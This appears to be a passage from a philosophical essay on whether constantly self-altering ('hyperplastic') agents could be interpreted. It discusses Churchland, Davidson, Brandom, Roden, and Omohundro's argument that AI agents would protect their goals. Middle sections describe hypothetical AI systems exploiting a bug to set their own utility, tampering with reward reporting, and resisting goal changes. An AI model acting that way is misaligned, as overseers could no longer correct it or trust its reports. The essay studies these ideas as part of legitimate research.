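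The objection succeeds only when the agents change slowly. Bakker's argument therefore depends on the same premise as Roden's, that the agents change constantly.

Bakker's "Augmentation Paradox", which he restates in the same piece, also applies to agents that fall short of the ideal limit. The paradox is that the more people improve an inherited mental capacity, the more they degrade every other inherited capacity that relied on its original form. On this view, understanding fails gradually as an agent becomes hyperplastic, depending on which capacities have changed and what relied on them. But an improvement degrades only the capacities that relied on the original form. Spectacles improve eyesight and leave their wearers as easy to understand as before, so an agent could presumably make many alterations without becoming harder for its neighbours to understand.

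### Folk psychology as a false theory

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues for a more drastic conclusion. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, quote a definition of eliminative materialism as the thesis that the common-sense view of the mind is "a radically false theory". On this thesis, a completed neuroscience will eventually displace, rather than smoothly reduce, both the theory's principles and the things it says exist. Protevi (2016), in a teaching outline of Churchland's paper, separates the claim that beliefs and desires do not exist from the claim that the kind of rationality folk psychology assumes does not match how thinking really works.

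Churchland calls folk psychology a theory, meaning that it consists of generalisations that people use to explain and predict behaviour, such as that someone who fears that something will happen wants it not to happen. These generalisations can be judged like those of any other theory, and he judges them harshly because they explain little about mental illness, sleep or learning, have barely improved since the ancient Greeks, and fit badly with what the natural sciences have found out about the brain. Theories with similar records have turned out to be wrong before. For example, chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, which they later concluded did not exist.

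A false theory can still be useful. The lecture notes *PHL471* compare folk psychology with a medicine that stopped developing long ago, at an early stage. Such a medicine could still have helped many patients. Churchland can thus say that talk of belief is false but often works, while Roden can say that it is true but would not work at all for some agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* counts anyone who denies that some type of thing exists as an eliminativist, as Holbach denied free will in the eighteenth century. In that sense Churchland is an eliminativist about beliefs and Roden is not, because the instrumental elimination Roden predicts is the loss of a practice.

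The difference shows most clearly in an agent that can read its own brain perfectly but never changes it.

| | Talk of belief among humans | An agent that reads its brain but never edits it | An agent that constantly rebuilds its brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roden | May be true and is useful | Could go on using it | Could not use it |
| Bakker | A shortcut that works in familiar conditions | Could mostly go on using it, though knowledge of the machinery might unsettle it | Could not use it |
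| Churchland | False, though often useful | Should replace it with neuroscience | Should replace it, and would have had reason to before the first edit |

Churchland thinks the agent never had beliefs, so editing makes no difference to whether it has them. His argument therefore supports Roden's prediction that such agents would drop folk psychology, but not the claim that self-alteration would be the cause. It also conflicts with Roden's starting point, because Roden asks whether an agent could work out what it will believe after an alteration, which assumes that agents have beliefs.

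Churchland expects neuroscience to explain people better than folk psychology does, so his view doesn't imply that a hyperplastic agent would be hard to understand either. A mature neuroscience could be the "entirely different idiom" that Roden says hyperplastic agents would need. But it might not work for long. A neuroscience of human brains consists largely of generalisations about how human brains are built, and generalisations of this kind would stop applying to an agent that kept rebuilding itself as quickly as its rules about belief did. The agent might have to go back to basic physics each time, which would take far more calculation.

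### Whether folk psychology is a theory

Van der Burg and Eardley accept that Churchland's argument is valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is an empirical theory. In their view, ordinary people who explain actions by beliefs and desires are not doing science. They also think that Churchland relies on an unacknowledged promise about what neuroscience will achieve. This is a serious weakness, because his thesis requires neuroscience to displace beliefs rather than explain them, and nobody can yet show which it will do.

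Folk psychology may be more like a skill than a theory. Roden describes this view in his chapter on Brandom. Philosophers such as Dennett take talk of belief and desire to be a social "craft" for evaluating and predicting other rational agents, not a set of claims about states inside their heads. On this view, a discovery about what is inside the head could not show that the craft was false.

Churchland can reply that a craft used for prediction still involves expectations about what people will do, and that these can be wrong whether or not anyone calls them a theory. Others object that talk of belief sets standards for good thinking and so cannot be a description that science might correct. Churchland answers, in a passage quoted in *PHL471*, that people would keep their concern with such standards and rebuild it at the level of a mature neuroscience. *PHL471* adds that even if the truth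 of folk psychology entails that people follow certain norms, its falsity does not entail that they follow none.

The first reply seems right about prediction, but it does not show that there are no beliefs, which is what Churchland needs. Mistaken expectations show only that someone has practised the craft badly or in conditions that do not suit it. The second reply depends on the same promise about neuroscience that van der Burg and Eardley complain about.

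The objection is much weaker against Bakker and Roden, because a craft can become useless even if it cannot be false. But Dennett's craft is for evaluating agents as well as predicting them, and an unpredictable agent might still have good or bad reasons for what it does.

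## The view that self-altering agents would keep their goals fixed

Roden's and Bakker's arguments both depend on an agent that changes constantly. In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro argues that almost any agent that can alter itself would keep its goals unchanged. If he is right, people might be able to understand the agent by what it is trying to achieve, no matter how much else about it changed.

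### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a short talk on the 2008 paper, considers any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. One action it can choose is to alter its own software, which has unusually lasting effects. A faster algorithm helps the system for the rest of its existence, but a small accidental change of goal does harm, by the system's present standards, for just as long. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and then acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. After that change it would work against everything it used to want, so the book-loving agent has a strong reason to prevent it.

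Omohundro represents goals by a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number for its desirability. An agent whose preferences don't fit any such function can waste its resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects an agent that can inspect itself to repair faults like this.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips. It can keep this goal and make 100 clips, or it can edit itself to value only stamps and make 90 stamps and, as a by-product, 10 clips. After the edit, it would see no reason to change back. But it makes the choice while it still values only clips, so it compares 100 clips with 10 and keeps its goal.

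The same reasoning applies to most goals. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

- An agent may have a goal about its own goal. If it wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero, it can get what it wants only by altering that function.
- A utility function may take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- An agent may gain by making a threat believable. If it gives itself a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and shows this desire to its opponents, they may leave it alone.

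Omohundro calls these "odd cases", but the last seems fairly ordinary, since any agent that deals with others might need to deter them. Haggstrom (2020), introducing a paper he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, says that theories like Omohundro's need careful scrutiny once an AI has to interact with other agents. For instance, a paperclip-maker might make itself extremely averse to giving in to blackmail. This would change its goals, but someone who knew its old goals and its situation could have predicted the change.

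### The power to change and its use

A hyperplastic agent could delete any of its desires, but that doesn't mean anyone should expect it to. Most adults could give all their savings to a stranger tonight, but they have no reason to, so their families can safely assume they won't. An outsider taking Dennett's intentional stance who learned that an agent valued paperclips could predict that it would look for wire, even if it had rebuilt its memory since yesterday.

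Omohundro's argument helps an interpreter much more with an agent's goals than with its beliefs. The paperclip-maker has a reason to keep its beliefs about wire accurate, but no reason to keep its belief that Lima is the capital of Peru, which it might delete to save space. Roden's claim that an alteration could remove a belief regardless of the evidence for it therefore still holds for many beliefs. Omohundro's argument gives an interpreter reason to expect only stable goals and roughly accurate beliefs about whatever is relevant to them. This is still a considerable help, because the principle of charity doesn't require each of an agent's beliefs to last.

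### The conditions for keeping a goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, state Omohundro's argument mathematically and look for cases in which it fails. In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something to the world, and it also chooses the *policy*, or rule for selecting actions, that it will follow at the next step. In a second version it chooses its next utility function instead. They assume that it can make any such change at any time, which is close to Roden's definition of hyperplasticity. (Strictly, the agent can choose only policies that have names, such as computer programs. The possible policies always outnumber the possible actions, so no agent could have every policy among its options.)

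The agent that behaves as Omohundro expects is one that Everitt and colleagues call *realistic*. In slightly simplified notation, it values an action *a* after a history *h* as

Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ · V_now(h′, π_next) ].

E is the expected value, h′ is the history one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. The agent uses its present utility function, u_now, to score both the next step and everything after it. V_now is the score for everything after the next step, assuming the agent follows π_next, the policy it has just chosen.

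A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but also assumes that it will keep following its present policy after the edit. Here is how each might score the paperclip-maker's two options and a third, which is to adopt a goal that every outcome satisfies perfectly and that leads the agent to make nothing.

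| | Keep the clip goal | Adopt the stamp goal | Adopt a goal that anything satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 90 | The highest possible score |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The hedonistic agent takes the third option. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a machine that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic machine would exploit the bug and lose interest in chess. The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options, so it may wreck itself by accident.

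Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is the best one by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that function in the situations it actually reaches. If the agent adopted a policy that would do worse after some possible observation, its expected score would be lower than if it had kept the old policy, because it gives every possible observation some probability. The change therefore could not have been its best action. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) has an earlier proof that an agent will not change its utility function, but it assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later proof does not need this assumption. Under the later result, the agent may still make itself faster or redesign itself endlessly, provided that its choices remain as good as before.

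The proof applies only if the agent knows what its edits will do. It also assumes that the agent's way of forming expectations is fixed, since in both versions of the model the agent can alter its policy or its goal but not its beliefs. And a fixed goal may not be the one that observers attribute to the agent. The chess machine's original goal was to receive a high reward signal, so even a realistic version might tamper with the program that reports the results. An observer who thought it wanted to win at chess would then badly misunderstand it, even though its goal had never changed.

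### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent can also become unable to use a goal that it hasn't changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. The formula for its goal may be intact, but it refers to things that may not exist in the agent's new model of the world, so the agent has to translate the formula before it can plan.

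De Blanc tested a method for translating goals on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five positions. A program searched for a mapping from the new positions to the old ones, and another back, that made each model predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible. In the best of ten runs, the two ends matched the old ends, and the middle position matched each of the old inner positions about equally. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everywhere else.

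This agrees with common sense, though de Blanc allows that the agent might, less plausibly, stand one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. Someone who knew only the old goal would have to guess where the agent would stand. De Blanc also says that his method is ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models.

The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, but a hyperplastic agent could replace both. It could not avoid this problem by defining its goal in terms of its sensory inputs, because new sensors would give it new kinds of input.

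### Knowing which edits are safe

Roden can accept everything Omohundro says about motives. An agent that loves books may badly want to go on loving them, but it also has to know which alterations would preserve that love, and Roden argues that it could not know this. Everitt and colleagues' results partly support him, because an agent that doesn't foresee the effects of its edits may well lose its goal. They assume such foresight and name it as the next assumption to relax.

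But an agent that knows it cannot foresee the effects has a reason to be careful, unlike the ignorant agent, which never considers them. Omohundro expects such systems to deliberate at length and study themselves in detail before changing anything. If Roden is right about how little they could find out, they might sensibly make few changes, or change only parts of themselves that have little to do with what they care about. Their design would then stay fairly constant, and generalisations from their past would keep working. So the obstacle Roden describes would discourage the continual change that his argument needs.

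An agent may still have reason to risk losing its goal, however, if taking the risk would advance that goal. Suppose that an edit would double the paperclip-maker's output but carries a one-in-ten risk of replacing its goal with one that produces no clips. The expected output rises from 100 clips to 0.9 × 200 = 180, so the agent should take the risk. If it planned ten such edits in a row, continuing only while its goal survived, the expected output would be about 35,700 clips, but the chance of the goal surviving all ten would be only about 35 per cent. How stable an agent's goals would be therefore depends on how much it stands to gain and how well it can foresee the results, and Omohundro's argument does not establish either.

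### Goals stated in computational terms

Omohundro's defenders can also reply that the agent could describe its goal as a computation, rather than in terms of belief and desire or physics. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that does this. Its starting software contains axioms that describe how each instruction changes the machine's state, the machine's information about its environment, and how to calculate utility. Under one sample axiom, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. The machine can work out how a rewrite would affect its total reward without any law connecting circuits with desires.

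This seems to be a good answer to Roden's problem about planning. An agent that knows how its hardware works can often infer what a circuit computes from its physical makeup, and Roden requires that the entries on an Agenda can be inferred in this way. Roden would presumably accept this answer, because an Agenda stated in computational terms is still not psychological.

It is less clear that such a goal would help anyone interpret the agent. Omohundro compares a chess robot that aims to win games with one that aims to maximise the number in the register that counts its wins. The second goal is easy to state as a computation and easy to check after an edit, but the robot could achieve it by raising the number without ever playing. Omohundro therefore recommends stating goals in terms of what should happen in the world. This also helps an outsider, who can predict moves from "it wants to win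 at chess" but may not be able to from "it maximises this register". But a formula can stay exactly the same after an edit while new sensors or a new picture of the world change what it refers to. The agent can check the formula by computation, but checking that it is still about chess is harder, and is closer to the interpretation that Roden says would fail.

A philosopher who, unlike Roden, defines desires by their causal role would see less of a gap here and might count the stored formula, together with its effects on behaviour, as a desire.

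### Proof in advance, or trial and measurement

Schmidhuber's machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite when it finds a proof that doing so now would yield more utility than leaving the software as it is and continuing to search for something better. The rewrite may replace almost any of the software, including the proof searcher. The machine may also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better, judged by the old one. This requirement builds Omohundro's argument into the design.

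However, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. The proofs are reliable only if the axioms describe the hardware correctly. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation "remained elusive" until agents built on large language models appeared.

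In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with tests. Their system begins with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

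The agents could change their tools and working methods. For example, they learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. They could not change the language model or the procedure that keeps the archive and selects agents from it. Their goal stayed fixed because the researchers had prevented them from changing it, so the experiment does not test whether self-altering agents would choose to protect their goals.

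Work by Zhang and colleagues bears on whether agents can foresee the effects of their edits. They gave up on proof because, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes will help. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent working in another, depending on how the language model was trained. So an agent may know exactly what it has changed in its code without knowing how it will behave, which limits the reply that appeals to computational goals.

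Another result from Zhang and colleagues counts against Roden's claim that generalisations from earlier alterations would not be much help once an agent's design had changed. They took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with others. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the edited agent solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks, and the original agent solved 19 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. The edits still helped with a different model, though the size of the benefit varied greatly. These are scores on programming tasks, and changing the language model is much less drastic than what Roden has in mind, but the result shows that lessons from earlier alterations can still be useful after a major part is replaced.

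Later systems can alter more. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. This brings them closer to hyperplasticity, though editing software still falls far short of it.

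### Editing the test of who one is

An agent that wants its later self to share its goals needs a way to check that it does. The paperclip-maker might test each proposed successor in a thousand imaginary situations and accept it only if it makes the same choices the paperclip-maker would. But the test is also part of the agent, so the agent could edit it, and a successor that wants to make stamps instead might pass a looser test.

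In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that self-modification of this kind threatens the idea that one agent persists through the changes. In Perrier's formal model, an operator U updates the system and an operator D distinguishes its parts. If their order makes no difference, so that UD = DU, an update preserves those distinctions. In *strong* self-modification, the order matters because the update disturbs every part that D distinguishes. Perrier proves that the disturbance normally spreads to any self-description the system builds from those distinctions, and concludes that the system's identity then depends on which feature someone chooses to treat as fixed.

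This conclusion is stronger than the definitions support. Suppose an update to a four-part system swaps part 1 with part 2 and part 3 with part 4. The update moves every part, so it counts as strong. But the *pair* of parts 1 and 2 stays where it was, and that pair could serve as a fixed mark of identity. Perrier claims only that no such mark is available "in general". Perrier also says that existing systems do not reach strong self-modification, and lists the Darwin Gödel Machine as one that alters the framework it uses to evaluate its policies. That classification fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' description, in which the selection procedure is fixed.

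Even if Perrier is right about identity, Omohundro's argument may still hold. Relaxing the test is itself an edit, and a paperclip-maker that foresaw that this would lead to a stamp-maker would reject the edit for the same reason that it rejects the stamp goal. The paperclip-maker also need not care whether its successor is the same agent. It wants there to be paperclips, so it would prefer an unrelated agent that made 100 of them to a later self that made 10.

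## The view that an agent must be answerable to reasons

Omohundro counts the paperclip-maker as an agent because it has a goal and acts on it, even though it never has to explain itself to anyone. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant set a higher standard, on which an agent must be able to give reasons for what it does and accept correction when the reasons are bad. If they are right, an agent that nobody could interpret is a contradiction in terms, so a machine that rewrote itself beyond interpretation would stop being an agent.

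### Davidson on thought and language

Roden takes his premise about psychophysical laws from Davidson, but two of Davidson's other essays count against the idea of an uninterpretable agent. According to Roden's summary in his chapter on Brandom, Davidson argues in "Thought and Talk" that only creatures with a language have beliefs. To believe that there is a cat behind the wall is to hold this true. Someone who holds a thing true must understand that it could be false, so she needs the idea of a mistaken belief, and therefore the concept of belief. She can have that concept only if she uses it, by judging other people right or wrong about the same cat. To say what they are right or wrong about, she needs a language she shares with them.

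Davidson gives the example of a dog that hears its master come home. People say the dog knows its master is home. Its master is also the president of the bank, but nobody has any idea how to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. With a person there is a way to settle it, because she may accept one sentence and reject the other.

The example shows that a dog's beliefs, if it has any, lack the fine distinctions that sentences make, but it doesn't show that the dog has none. The inference from holding something true to having the concept of belief also seems to need more support. A dog that runs to the door, meets a stranger and backs away seems to have made a mistake and corrected it without thinking about beliefs, but Davidson has to say that it only changed its behaviour.

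In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson denies that anyone can make sense of a language they could never translate, even in principle. Suppose an explorer records noises on another planet and claims that they are speech. If they are, some of them are presumably true. But Davidson thinks people understand truth in a foreign language only through statements such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", which provide a translation. An explorer who says the noises are largely true but untranslatable no longer has any reason to call them speech.

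Davidson doubts that reaching the alien language in stages would solve this problem. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how anyone would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might say so, but an English speaker who could not understand the result would have to wonder whether she had understood the Saturnians.

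Roden could accept all of this about hyperplastic agents, since he thinks that talk of meaning and belief would be no use for them. Davidson's view of action causes him more trouble. A woman who turns on the light may also, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Davidson counts alerting him as something she did because she did it intentionally under another description, "turning on the light". On this view, something without intentions would never do anything, and so could not be an agent.

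### Brandom's game of reasons

Brandom says much more about what a creature must be able to do to think. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a child. But the child also knows that whatever is red is coloured, and she can say why she thinks the thing is red if someone doubts her. Brandom calls creatures that can do this *sapient*, and those that only respond reliably to their surroundings merely *sentient*.

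In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Whoever asserts something takes on a commitment, and may or may not be entitled to it. Listeners keep track of both the commitment and the entitlement. Suppose Ben sees a figure in a red costume on the side of a skyscraper and says that Spiderman is climbing the building. A listener who knows that Spiderman is Peter Parker can take Ben to be committed to the claim that Peter Parker is climbing the building. Ben doesn't know that they are the same person, so he isn't yet entitled to draw that conclusion himself. What follows from a word therefore depends on the speaker's other assumptions, and understanding a speaker means keeping track of what follows for them as well as for oneself.

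Brandom agrees with Dennett that people talk about belief to make sense of agents in terms of their reasons, but he thinks Dennett leaves out the interpreter. On Brandom's view, a frog catching flies has beliefs only in the sense that an observer can usefully treat it as having them. But if the observer's own thoughts depended in the same way on another observer, and so on without end, no one would really be interpreting anything. So some creatures must have thoughts in their own right, and Brandom proposes that these are creatures that treat one another as having commitments and entitlements.

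On this account, a belief is a social standing, more like a debt than a sentence written in the brain. A hyperplastic agent that belonged to no community would therefore have no beliefs, however well its circuits worked.

### Persons who need not be human

An agent does not need a human body to be answerable to reasons. In *Will the Posthuman Age be Postmoral?*, a summary of his book *Posthuman Personhood*, Wennemann (2013) distinguishes being biologically human ("humanB") from being morally human, or a person ("humanM"). He argues that all humanB beings are persons, because they belong to a kind capable of agency, but that there is no contradiction in a person who is not humanB. A robot might be such a person, though nobody yet knows whether the laws of nature allow it. The robot would have to be "self-legislating", which for a Kantian means able to govern itself by principles it recognises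 as reasons.

The philosopher Reza Negarestani separates reason from biology in a similar way. In *The Inhuman*, Negarestani (2022) holds that if the capacity for self-determination and self-revision distinguishes humans, they ought to take part in a collective project of reworking what it means to be human. His book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) follows an imaginary infant machine called Kanzi as it acquires the abilities a mind needs. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a long review of the book, Moynihan (2019) explains that Kanzi first receives the causal machinery and then a language. It counts as having a mind only when it can hold others to account and answer to them in turn. Negarestani sums up his view as a "necessary link between intelligence and the intelligible".

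Negarestani's ideal thinker and Roden's hyperplastic agent can both change anything about themselves. But Negarestani's thinker revises itself for reasons that it could defend to others, whereas Roden's agent picks physical alterations from an Agenda that it could not usefully write in terms of reasons.

Roden calls views like Wennemann's *anthropologically bounded posthumanism*, because they use the conditions of human agency to limit what any future agent could be like. He sets out the reasoning behind them roughly as follows:

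1. Every agent satisfies certain conditions.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that these conditions apply to all agents.
3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
5. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would satisfy the conditions.

Wennemann and Brandom would say that answerability to reasons is one of the conditions. Roden denies that anyone has established this.

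Replying to Roden in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, Wennemann (2016) says that *Posthuman Life* "seems to break the bounds of sense" because Roden tries to conceive of a being so alien that humans could not cognise it. Wennemann asks whether anyone could recognise such a being as a person if its existence fell outside every available category of personhood. He compares the move from human to posthuman with the leap from one kind of thing to another that Aristotle banned from scientific proofs because it makes the terms ambiguous. He also allows, with some irony, that the strangeness of Roden's approach might suggest that it is on the right track.

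The objection is only partly fair. Roden claims only that nobody could read hyperplastic agents' thoughts, so he can still describe in ordinary words what they do. But Wennemann's question about recognition does apply to the word "agent". Roden is applying a human concept when he calls them agents, and he needs to say what makes it fit.

### Where the rules come from

Roden replies to Brandom that nobody has explained what the norms depend on. They can't all be rules that speakers consult, because a speaker would need further rules for applying those, and so on without end. Brandom says that norms are implicit in what people do, rather than facts that exist whether or not anyone cares about them. Roden asks what about people's behaviour makes it count as following one norm rather than another.

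Regular behaviour can't be the whole answer, for a reason that Brandom takes from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that a girl has only ever added numbers below 57, and has always given the right answer. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit a function that Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If she now says that 60 and 70 make 130, she has followed the first rule and broken the second, and if she says 5, the reverse is true. Whatever she says will count as going on in the same way under some rule, and her past answers can't show which rule is hers.

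Brandom also denies that what the girl *would* say about larger numbers settles which rule she is following, because people are disposed to make mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one, her dispositions would make her a perfect follower of some odd rule instead of a poor follower of the ordinary one. The philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil have a reply, which Roden mentions only in a note. They take a disposition to be a real state that something else can block, so two people could give the same answers even if one is disposed to add and the other is disposed to follow quus but something interferes. If Martin and Heil are right, rules could rest on natural facts. But dogs have dispositions too, so a normativist (a philosopher who explains thought by norms) who accepted their reply would find it harder to maintain that only speakers can think.

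Brandom himself answers that people make actions correct or incorrect by treating them as such. He accepts that speakers descend from animals without language and "did not arise by magic", so he needs a way of treating actions as correct or incorrect that such animals could manage. His model is a ticket-taker at a door, who admits only people with tickets. By taking a ticket, the ticket-taker entitles its holder to enter. He doesn't need to think about entitlement to do this, only to have a reliable habit of responding differently to people with and without tickets.

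Several critics, including Dennett and Anandi Hattiangadi, have used Brandom's argument about regularities against this model. Suppose the ticket-taker opens the door to a woman with a ticket. He may be applying a rule that tickets admit people, but his action also fits a rule that admits everyone, a rule that admits only ticket holders born within five miles, and a rule that bars everybody, which he has just broken by mistake. His habits don't determine which rule applies. He could settle it by judging that she is entitled to enter because she has a ticket, but then he would already have the kind of thought that Brandom set out to explain.

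The philosopher Joseph Heath proposed that norms arise when two creatures each expect the other's responses and settle into a shared pattern. This proposal faces the same difficulty, because expecting is already a kind of thought. Without expectations, the two creatures are no different from two pendulum clocks that synchronize because they hang on the same beam.

Someone could instead say that the ticket-taker follows whichever rule a competent interpreter would find in his behaviour. This makes the case determinate again, since anyone who has been to a theatre will see that he admits people with tickets, wherever they were born. But the account now depends on an interpreter who can already think about rules, and it doesn't explain what gives her that ability or how different from humans an interpreter might be. Roden says that until someone explains this, the idea of being interpretable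 "in principle" is "ill defined".

He concludes that accounts which appeal to interpretation are unilluminating, though not necessarily false. He thinks the practice of interpreting is "dark" in the same way as some aspects of experience, since people learn little about its underlying nature by engaging in it. Human practice is therefore no guide to the whole range of possible agents.

The missing explanation weakens Brandom's claim, though it doesn't show that an agent could do without reasons. People knew that a fire needs air long before anyone could explain burning, so it's possible to know that one thing requires another without knowing why. But they learned this by watching many fires go out. Nobody has a comparable range of agents to study, and Brandom bases his claim about all agents on reflection about speakers.

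### The best answer for the normativist

A normativist can refuse Roden's demand for an explanation. The answer, which Moynihan finds in Negarestani, is that words such as "ought" and "correct" regulate how people should use descriptive words and do not describe anything themselves. So anyone who asks which fact about the ticket-taker makes one rule the real one is asking for a description of something that doesn't describe. Moynihan compares this to trying to conjugate a noun. Negarestani accepts that science should explain the physical processes behind thinking, but denies that this would explain what thoughts are insofar as rules govern them.

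Moynihan adds that anyone who doubts the importance of rules must still follow the rules of a language to state that doubt. Roden, for instance, expects his readers to take "ticket" to mean ticket, although their past use of the word fits countless other meanings.

This is a good reply to somebody who doubts that humans follow norms, but Roden doesn't doubt that. He says there is nothing problematic about people interpreting speakers and texts. Showing that everyone who argues must follow rules does not show that everything that acts must be able to argue. The refusal also leaves Brandom without the account he wants of how norms began among animals that had none.

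Moynihan thinks that the reply does limit what other minds could be like, and applies it to what Roden calls "Posthuman Possibility Space", the range of ways posthumans could arise. He grants that there are probably far more possible intelligences than the human one. But he believes that all intelligible talk about them presupposes a grasp of what is right and what is wrong, and that this sets boundaries on the space itself.

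The inference seems to fail, because people can talk about volcanoes only by following the rules of a language, yet volcanoes follow no rules. Negarestani's link between intelligence and the intelligible suggests a better version of the argument. Calling something intelligent, unlike calling it a volcano, means saying that it gets things right, which requires a standard. But that standard could belong to the speaker rather than the creature, just as a judge at a dog show marks each jump by rules the dog doesn't know.

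### Agency without reasons

Roden still needs to explain what he means by "agent", because his definition of a hyperplastic agent relies on the word. In *Posthuman Life* he proposes *functional autonomy*. Such a system maintains itself and can exploit the world to survive, while also becoming useful to other things. Functional autonomy comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces it, for example, and a new skill increases it. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, Roden suggests that it could belong to a superintelligent machine that has no society and wants only to make paperclips, or to an immense computer that draws its energy from a whole star.

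That article uses jazz to argue against the philosopher Ray Brassier, who thinks that a free agent must be able to represent its own rules in language and modify them. The pianist Herbie Hancock once played a note he was certain was wrong in a performance with Miles Davis, and Davis's response made it feel right. Roden argues that no rule explains this. If Hancock had already learned a rule that allowed the note, it would not have sounded wrong to him. He could not have learned one from Davis's response either, because learning a rule takes repetition and the response was new. The players therefore acted skilfully and freely without a rule to guide them.

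The case counts against Brassier's emphasis on rules more than against the general idea that agents answer to reasons. Hancock heard the note as wrong and then as right, and could later tell the story. Roden concedes that the players may have assumed their feelings were reliable, which is a kind of judgement about correctness. An improviser that had never held anyone to any standard would be a better counterexample, but it would be harder to say why its actions counted as improvising.

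Functional autonomy is also a very weak requirement. A bacterium maintains itself and feeds on what it finds, so it presumably has a little. Roden may not mind, but his argument about hyperplastic agents needs more than a bacterium has. A hyperplastic agent chooses its alterations because they would satisfy its Agenda, and a bacterium makes no such choice when it repairs its membrane. For the agent to choose in this way, something must make an entry on the Agenda an aim and not just another cause of what the system does next.

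It seems that an agent could have aims beyond bare survival without being able to exchange reasons. A crow that bends a wire to hook food out of a tube is trying to get the food, although it could never defend its method to another crow. But people recognize this aim by working out what the crow wants and what it believes is in the way. Roden says that such descriptions would fail for hyperplastic agents, so he needs another way to tell that they have aims. Omohundro's utility functions might provide one if the agent kept pursuing the same outcomes as it altered itself.

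### The dilemma about recognising agents

In his 2018 article, Roden comes to doubt that even self-maintenance is necessary. Living things maintain themselves by keeping something steady, such as a body temperature or a boundary with the outside. He sees no reason to assume that posthumans would have fixed limits like these. The only constant in a hyperplastic agent's structure would be its hyperplasticity, so it would not be self-maintaining in any sense related to known forms of life.

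Without self-maintenance, no standard remains for picking out agents that people could not interpret. Roden presents the result as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastics are agents although nobody could recognise them as such, so the concept of agency must extend beyond the human ability to apply it. Charybdis finds this absurd. She says that being an agent and being recognisable as one must go together, so hyperplastics are not agents.

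Roden thinks it doesn't help to concede that the appeal to interpreters has no firm foundation. The principle that an agent must be answerable to reasons would then amount to the claim that agents are whatever people call agents, given their present practices. That claim can't settle much about a future in which those people and practices might be gone.

Roden gives less attention to Scylla's problem. A concept can sensibly cover things that nobody could recognise. Some dinosaurs surely left no fossils, and nobody will ever identify them, but the claim that they existed makes sense because people know what would make something a dinosaur. Functional autonomy had given Roden a similar account of what would make something an agent. Having given it up, he can't say what makes a hyperplastic an agent rather than a very complicated process like the weather.

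The problem extends to the rest of Roden's philosophy. He defines posthumans as agents that began within human society and its technology and now act outside it. He restricts the definition to agents so that ruins and discarded phones don't count. But he admits in the same article that, without a definite concept of agency, he has no principled way to identify such a break from human society when it happens.

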